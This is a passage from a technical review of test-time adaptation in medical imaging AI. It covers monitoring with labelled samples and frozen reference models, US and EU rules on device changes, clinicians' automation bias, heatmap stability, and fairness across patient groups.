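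### How many labelled patients a check needs

A fall in sensitivity can only show up among patients who have the disease. To notice a fall from $p_0$ to $p_1$ with a probability of 80%, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, a single check needs roughly this many of them:

$$n=\left[\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right]^2$$

The table starts from a known sensitivity of 90% and uses the prevalence of oedema on the Stanford and NIH radiographs.

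| Sensitivity falls to | Patients with the disease | Radiographs at 17% prevalence | Radiographs at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20 | 120 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 70 | 410 | 3,500 |
| 85% | 250 | 1,500 | 12,500 |

At 200 radiographs a day, collecting 3,500 takes more than two weeks, plus the wait for labels. Weekly checks would require even more patients to keep false alarms rare.

Large failures, such as the missed oedema at Stanford, are much easier to find. A model with the sensitivity measured at NIH, 0.424, would miss oedema in six out of six affected patients less than 4% of the time. About 35 consecutive Stanford radiographs would include six patients with oedema, so one afternoon of labelling would probably have revealed the problem.

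### A frozen copy and other controls

The most useful control is to run a frozen copy of the source model alongside the adapting model on every image. If the two give different yes-or-no answers for 50 of 1,000 patients, exactly one model is right for each of those 50, so labelling them is enough to compare the models' accuracy. If the frozen copy is right for 33 and the adapting model for 17, the frozen copy is probably more accurate, because it would lead by that much less than 2% of the time if the models were equally accurate.

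Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, use labels in a similar way. Their system records every candidate model's final prediction before it gets the label, so one label scores all the models on the same image. It stops asking for labels when more could not change the choice of model. Comparing models does not reveal errors they share, so the hospital also has to label a random sample of the patients on whom the models agree.

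A fixed set of labelled images can show whether an update has damaged the model. The software must run these images without learning from them, and if the method uses batch statistics, it must keep them in the same batches each time. Images from the old hospital reveal collapse and forgetting, but they cannot show whether the model works on the new scanner. Testing that requires local images, which are valid only until the hospital changes the scanner again.

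A hospital can set limits on the share of positive findings without needing labels. If a model normally flags 10% of 200 daily radiographs, limits of three standard deviations allow between 8 and 32 positives a day, so the hospital would notice on the first day if the model began calling every image normal. If the model normally flags 2%, a day without positives is not unusual, and the hospital would have to count over a week, with about 28 positives expected. When an alarm is caused by a rise in positives, comparing the adapting model with the frozen copy helps to explain it. The patients or the scanner have probably changed if both models flag more patients, whereas the updates are the likely cause if only the adapting model does.

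The hospital should also save each version of the weights and record which version produced each patient's result. If a version turns out to be faulty, staff can then find the patients it affected. For methods that change only the normalisation layers, a saved version can be less than 1% of the model's size. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey of models that keep adapting, warns that weights can retain statistical traces of the images used for adaptation, so saved versions may need the same protection as patient data.

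An alarm can trigger an automatic return to the source model. Resetting on a fixed schedule is simpler, but *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports that scheduled resets can come too early or too late, and that accuracy drops after each full reset. The paper proposes resetting only the layers nearest the output, and only when the risk of collapse is high. But a partial reset creates another untested combination of weights, so a full return to a tested version is easier for a hospital to check.

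The frozen source model is not always a safe fallback. At Stanford it would have kept missing nearly all the oedema. If the source model also fails its checks, the hospital has to stop using the model for that finding.

Methods that restore the source model after every patient need less monitoring because, as Wang and colleagues point out, drift cannot accumulate between cases. The hospital still needs to compare their results with those of the frozen copy.

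### Planned changes under US rules

In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA first issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024), and issued the current version in August 2025. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely effects. The agency reviews the plan with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each one. Some changes still require a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

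The guidance consists of recommendations, and how it would apply to test-time adaptation is open to interpretation. A plan to retrain a model twice a year and test each version on labelled cases fits the guidance well. Updating the model after every patient fits less well, because the manufacturer would have to show in advance that thousands of unknown versions will be safe. The manufacturer would probably have to define the update procedure, limit how much the weights can change, and specify which test results trigger a return to the source model.

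### Two sets of EU rules

In the European Union, both medical device law and the AI Act cover AI imaging products. If an independent assessor (a notified body) has certified a device's technical documentation, changes that could affect the device's safety or performance need the assessor's approval under Annex IX of the Medical Device Regulation. Under the same regulation, anyone who modifies a device in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's responsibilities. A hospital that adds its own adaptation method to a commercial product could fall under that rule.

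Under the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment. The Act also requires providers of such systems to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Training on pseudo-labels carries a closely related risk.

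These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. The law firm Steptoe says the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026 and left the Act's core requirements unchanged. According to Taylor Wessing, another law firm, the start date for high-risk AI in medical devices moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Which duties will apply then is also partly undecided. Under the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the European Commission may limit certain duties where device law already gives equal or better protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the details. These include the duty concerning biased outputs but not the rule on changes determined in advance. Device law may also change. The Commission proposed a reform in December 2025, and the European Parliament's public health committee has approved a version that largely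 keeps the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

### How the rules might apply to each type of method

Both legal systems regulate changes to a device in general terms, so the last column of this table is an interpretation.

| Method | What differs from one patient to the next | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed views and a fixed merging rule | Only the image | Part of the device if the manufacturer included it in the original review; a change to the device if someone adds it later |
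| Adaptation with a full reset after each patient | The weights, temporarily | A fixed procedure that the manufacturer has to validate as a whole, including the step size and number of steps |
| Lasting updates | The weights, permanently | A series of changes that needs an approved plan or further review |

A method that resets the model after each patient belongs in the middle row only if the reset restores everything. The prostate method of Dzikunu and colleagues does not restore everything, so a regulator could reasonably treat it as a device with lasting updates.

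It is unclear whether any authorised imaging device updates its own weights from unlabelled patient images. An approved change plan would not prove that a device does this, because the plan may cover only occasional retraining by the manufacturer.

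## How merged and adapted outputs can mislead clinicians

A clinician may read a device's results without knowing that the device adapts, even if a regulator knows. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) describes the display of a commercial tool that looks for clots in the lung arteries on CT. If the tool detects a clot, the scan moves to the top of the radiologist's queue with a bright orange alert, a preview of the key slice and a heatmap over the suspicious region. Otherwise the scan keeps its place and gets a grey marker. The study does not say that this tool adapts, but if the tool did adapt, or if its result were an average over eight views, a radiologist could not tell from the screen.

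### How readers respond to wrong suggestions

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue patches, first alone and two weeks later with a real detector's estimates. The detector had trained on only one of the three datasets that supplied the patches, which is close to the situation at a new hospital. It made substantial errors on about half of the patches.

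The detector reduced the experts' mean error from about 14 to 12 percentage points. But laboratories need at least 25% tumour cells for direct DNA sequencing, and at that cut-off the detector did more harm than good. Of 560 assisted judgements, 38 went from right to wrong after a wrong estimate from the detector, and 29 went from wrong to right after a correct one. In their final estimates, the experts gave their own first estimate a weight of 0.55 and the detector's a weight of 0.44. With a ten-second time limit, the detector's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48. No group repeated the task without the detector, so some of the 38 reversals may be ordinary variation between two readings.

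False marks from AI software misled less experienced radiologists more than experienced ones in a study of brain scans by Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*. Nine radiologists read 20 scans with and without commercial software that marks aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall. Half the scans had at least one false mark. The three least experienced readers rated 63.3% of the falsely marked places as certainly free of an aneurysm when they read without the software, but only 23.3% when they read with it. They also recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans with the software, compared with 9 without it. The three most experienced readers rated these places as certainly free of an aneurysm equally often both times.

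The same software also helped the inexperienced readers, raising their sensitivity from 0.69 to 1.00. Kim and colleagues may have strengthened the effect by showing all the readers five correct examples beforehand and telling them to look at the marks before the scan. Merging views by non-maximum suppression, which nearly doubled the false alarms in the dental study, would give inexperienced readers more false marks.

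Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, had eight pathologists grade 115 biopsies of the larynx with and without a model. The screen showed the model's prediction, a confidence score, a high- or low-confidence label, and a heatmap. Assistance raised sensitivity for invasive cancer from 0.827 to 0.888, or about 19 fewer missed cancers in 312 readings. The model was also wrong in 19 of the 35 readings that still missed a cancer. Those 19 readings came from six slides, all labelled low-confidence. In five of the 19, the pathologist had recognised the cancer when working alone. The less experienced pathologists did not act on the label.

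Experiments with invented suggestions have found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes one in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggested mammogram ratings, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

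Readers also accept a model's misses, and they accepted 70% of them in *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) shows how much such figures depend on the reference labels. Its 51 participants appeared to accept wrong AI answers in 15.6% of readings when the researchers used the dataset's original labels. The figure was 7.8% when the researchers used an independent radiologist's labels and only the 27 unambiguous images, and all of these errors were AI misses. When the researchers included borderline images and counted them as healthy, most of the errors were false alarms.

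Trust can also grow with use. In a study of 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists in one hospital system, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the tool flagged in its first year and 12% in its second. The radiologists may have learned when the tool was right, or they may have become less critical; the agreement figures are consistent with either explanation. If a model adapts, even well-founded trust could be out of date, because radiologists developed it while using an earlier version.

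None of these studies reports showing readers the output of an adapting model or of merged views, and no reader study appears to have done so. We can therefore only infer how clinicians would respond to such output from how they respond to other AI errors.

### When adaptation moves the heatmap

A heatmap colours the parts of an image that most influenced a model's prediction. Pathologists may use it to check whether the model relied on tumour or on something irrelevant, such as a fold in the tissue. *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology* (Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues, 2026) measured how much adaptation changes the heatmap.

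They adapted tumour classifiers to each of the five Camelyon hospitals, and classifiers of nine colorectal tissue types to a second group of patients. They compared 16 adaptation methods with no adaptation, using two convolutional networks (ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B3), two transformers (Swin-T and ViT-B/16) and Phikon-v2, a large model pretrained on tissue slides. Repeating every combination with different random seeds gave 2,958 runs, or 174 for each of the 17 conditions.

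Their main heatmap method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline image x′, such as a black one, and gradually blends in the real image x. It adds up how strongly the model's output f responds to each pixel i along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

After rescaling each heatmap to run from 0 to 1, they compared the maps from before and after adaptation on the same patches. Their stability index is the plain average of six measures:

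- structural similarity, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast;
- cosine similarity, which compares the relative sizes of all the pixel values;
- rank correlation, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which shows whether pixels keep their order of importance;
- the overlap between the most important 20% of pixels in each map;
- one minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how differently the two maps distribute importance;
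- one minus the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far importance would have to move to turn one map into the other.

The last two use distances that Bahumanya and colleagues first scaled to between 0 and 1. An index of 1 means the heatmap did not change. The table gives results for seven of the conditions. LAME pushes similar images towards the same class, and prototype adjustment replaces the model's class templates with ones built from new images it classified confidently.

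| Condition | Change in AUC | Change in calibration error | Index, all networks | Index, ResNet-50 | Index, EfficientNet-B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| New normalisation statistics | −0.016 | +0.010 | 0.786 | 0.633 | 0.479 |
| Tent | +0.001 | 0.000 | 0.849 | 0.895 | 0.482 |
| SAR | +0.001 | 0.000 | 0.934 | 0.893 | 0.834 |
| CoTTA | +0.001 | 0.000 | 0.900 | 0.839 | 0.776 |
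| LAME | 0.000 | +0.027 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Prototype adjustment | −0.134 | +0.199 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The figure of 0.786 for new normalisation statistics combines very different results. The heatmaps changed a great deal on the two convolutional networks, but the index was 1.000 on the other three networks, which use layer normalisation and so have no stored statistics to replace. The heatmaps also changed more with further adaptation. In one test, Tent's index fell from 0.890 after one step per batch to 0.864 after eight.

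The heatmaps changed, but no method raised the mean AUC by more than 0.001. A pathologist could therefore see the model highlight different tissue on the same slide with no real improvement in its predictions. However, a changed heatmap does not prove that the new prediction is worse, because the index measures distance from the source model, which may itself have relied on the wrong tissue at the new hospital.

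The ranking of the methods also depends on the type of heatmap. The rankings from Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, two common types, had a correlation of only 0.56. Part of that agreement is automatic, because conditions that leave the network unchanged score 1 with either type.

### Failures behind an unchanged heatmap

In 54 runs, AUC moved by less than 0.02 while calibration error rose by more than 0.05. Bahumanya and colleagues call these silent failures because a test of AUC alone would miss them. Of the 54, 51 came from two methods with a perfect stability index: LAME, with 31 (18% of its runs), and prototype adjustment, with 20 (11% of its runs).

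LAME and prototype adjustment change only how the software turns the network's features into a prediction. An index of exactly 1 suggests that the researchers computed the heatmaps from the original network, without this adjustment. A hospital that did the same would show the pathologist an adjusted score beside a heatmap that explains the original score.

A heatmap can also fail to reveal miscalibration even when it comes from the adapted model. Suppose adaptation doubles every logit, so a score of 0.80 becomes 0.94 and a score of 0.35 becomes 0.22. If 80% of patients who used to score 0.80 have the disease, the new score of 0.94 overstates their risk. The AUC does not change, because patients keep their order. If the heatmap explains the logit, its values also double, but it looks the same as before once it is rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

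Heatmaps have weaknesses even without adaptation. Bahumanya and colleagues note that they can change with software details and small changes to the image. Heatmaps also show which areas influenced a model's output but not how the model interpreted them, so a heatmap may highlight a tumour that the model classified as benign. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people reading radiographs received both a heatmap and a yes-or-no answer from an AI. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students).

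### Agreement that looks like a second opinion

A clinician who sees "8 of 8 views positive" may think of the views as eight readers. Suppose that 10% of patients have a disease, and a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by eight, which gives a probability of 47%. Positive results from three independent readers with the same accuracy would raise it to 98%, but three positive views that share all their errors leave it at 47%. Real views fall in between, much closer to 47% if their errors are strongly correlated.

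Clinicians seem to treat an AI's agreement with them as confirmation. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists, 50.8% said they trusted the AI when it agreed with them, and 3.1% when it did not. The 3.1% figure suggests that many would resist a wrong suggestion, although they may act differently from how they answer a survey. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports that when radiology residents gained or lost confidence in a mammogram rating without changing it, they mostly gave trust in the AI as their reason.

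The same problem affects hospitals where two radiologists read each scan. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, AI assistance raised agreement between readers from 0.52 to 0.74 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some of this increase may come from readers correcting mistakes. But if both readers have seen the same AI result, the second is a weaker check on the first.

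### Thresholds set before adaptation

Doubling every logit changes which patients a fixed alarm threshold selects. If a hospital raises an alarm at a score of 0.3, a patient who scored 0.35 no longer triggers one. With a threshold of 0.7, the same change adds alarms, because a score of 0.61 becomes 0.71.

A low-confidence warning with a preset threshold can fail in the same way. In the larynx study, the confidence score was the gap between the two highest class probabilities. Suppose these are 0.60 and 0.40, and the software shows a warning when the gap is below 0.30. Doubling the logit changes the probabilities to 0.69 and 0.31, which widens the gap from 0.20 to 0.38. The warning disappears, although the predicted class is the same and may still be wrong. All six misclassified cancer slides in that study carried such a warning, so a method that makes predictions more confident could remove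 the warning from the slides where pathologists need it.

Checking the overall calibration error can miss changes in how confidence relates to accuracy. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes a fixed model that processed photographs with one kind of distortion after another. The calibration error was about 20% for both the first and the last 1,000 images, but the relation between confidence and accuracy differed markedly. Even without adaptation, then, a score of 0.8 can correspond to a different accuracy in June than in January.

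### A new score on a follow-up scan

Suppose a patient's nodule has a malignancy score of 0.35 in January and 0.55 in July. A clinician may conclude that the nodule has changed, but the model may have changed instead. If x₁ and x₂ are the two scans and f₁ and f₂ the two versions of the model, the difference splits into two parts:

$$f_2(x_2)-f_1(x_1)=\bigl[f_2(x_2)-f_2(x_1)\bigr]+\bigl[f_2(x_1)-f_1(x_1)\bigr]$$

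The first part comes from the scans and the second from the model. To separate them, the hospital has to run the January scan through the July version. If the result is 0.50, the scans account for only 0.05 of the rise, and some of that may come from a different scanner or the patient taking a deeper breath.

The second part is zero for a fixed model, and for a method that fully resets the model after each patient, as long as neither uses random steps. Test-time augmentation often draws its rotations and noise at random, so two runs on the same scan can differ unless the software reuses those draws. Using batch statistics can also make two runs differ.

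No study seems to have measured how often clinicians make this mistake. The heatmap experiment offers indirect support because all its changes occurred on identical images. The boxes in Cao and colleagues' street scenes also changed while the images stayed the same.

### Unequal effects on groups of patients

In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) tested whether test-time augmentation narrows gaps in model performance between racial groups on chest radiographs. They averaged a fixed model's predictions over 12 distorted copies of each image. The gap in error rate fell from 0.055 to 0.047, the gap in calibration error from 0.015 to 0.013 and the gap in AUC from 0.040 to 0.037, but the gap in precision grew from 0.044 to 0.060.

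The confidence intervals were wide, so these changes could be due to chance. The distortions were extreme, with rotations up to 90 degrees and images shrunk to as little as 40% of their size. A narrower gap is not always an improvement, since it can come from worse results for the group on which the model worked best.

No study of medical images appears to report results by patient group for test-time adaptation without labels, but there is reason to expect unequal effects. If 90% of a hospital's patients belong to one group, that group dominates the new normalisation statistics and most of the updates. A gain of 2 points for this group and a loss of 5 points for everyone else would still raise the average by 1.3 points. *DELTA* (2023) found a similar pattern among classes of everyday photographs, where Tent shifted predictions further towards the dominant classes.

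Adaptation can also help the groups with the worst results. *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming* (2025) reports a 15% gain in accuracy over similar methods for the worst-off group in a dataset of online comments. Leaving a model unadapted also has risks. In *FairDomain* (2024), a glaucoma model lost AUC across gender, racial and ethnic groups when it was applied to another type of retinal image.

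Examining a model's internal features cannot replace measuring its performance for each patient group. Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, adapted a model with labels and checked how strongly its features revealed race. The early layers revealed race least but produced the largest gaps in performance between groups.

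### What to show the reader

A hospital that already runs a frozen copy of the source model can show its result beside the adapted one. It makes more sense to do this only when the two differ, because showing both every time would add clutter and could make two versions of one model look like two opinions. In the earlier example of 50 disagreements per 1,000 patients, both results would appear for about 10 of 200 radiographs a day. Bahumanya and colleagues also suggest comparing the adapted model's heatmaps with the frozen model's, and reviewing the case or returning to the frozen model if they differ too much, but this check would miss most of the silent failures they found.

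The software can also withhold a result. *REFIT* (2026) describes such a system for motion sensors worn in the wrong place. It corrects the data and then estimates the model's accuracy without labels. If the estimate is more than 0.10 below the accuracy on earlier users, the system prompts the wearer to put the sensor on again. In one analysis, estimates made after the correction separated successful corrections from failed ones with an AUC of 0.914, compared with 0.553 for estimates made before it. A hospital could likewise test an adaptation after making it and ask for an unaided reading if the adaptation fails, but after entropy minimisation the test should not rely on the model's confidence.

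The table sets out a display that would address the errors described above. No study has tested this combination with clinicians.

| Situation | What the screen could show |
|---|---|
| The adapted and frozen models agree | One result, with no count of agreeing views or models |
| They disagree | Both results, after the clinician has recorded an unaided reading |
| The software declines to give a result | "No AI result", with a marker that looks different from "nothing found" |
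| The patient has an earlier scan | Results for both scans from the same version |
| Any result | The model version and the merging rule, stored with the report |

Warnings are less reliable than withholding a doubtful result. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues propose a pop-up alert for low-confidence predictions, since a label and prior instruction were not enough. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings reduced the influence of a biased AI, but its experiments used fictitious tissue images and diseases. However, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites evidence that clinicians followed wrong advice on chest radiographs even after researchers had told them the system was unreliable. Frequent alerts also take up time. In the haemorrhage survey, a third of the radiologists said the time they spent on false alarms outweighed the tool's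 benefits.
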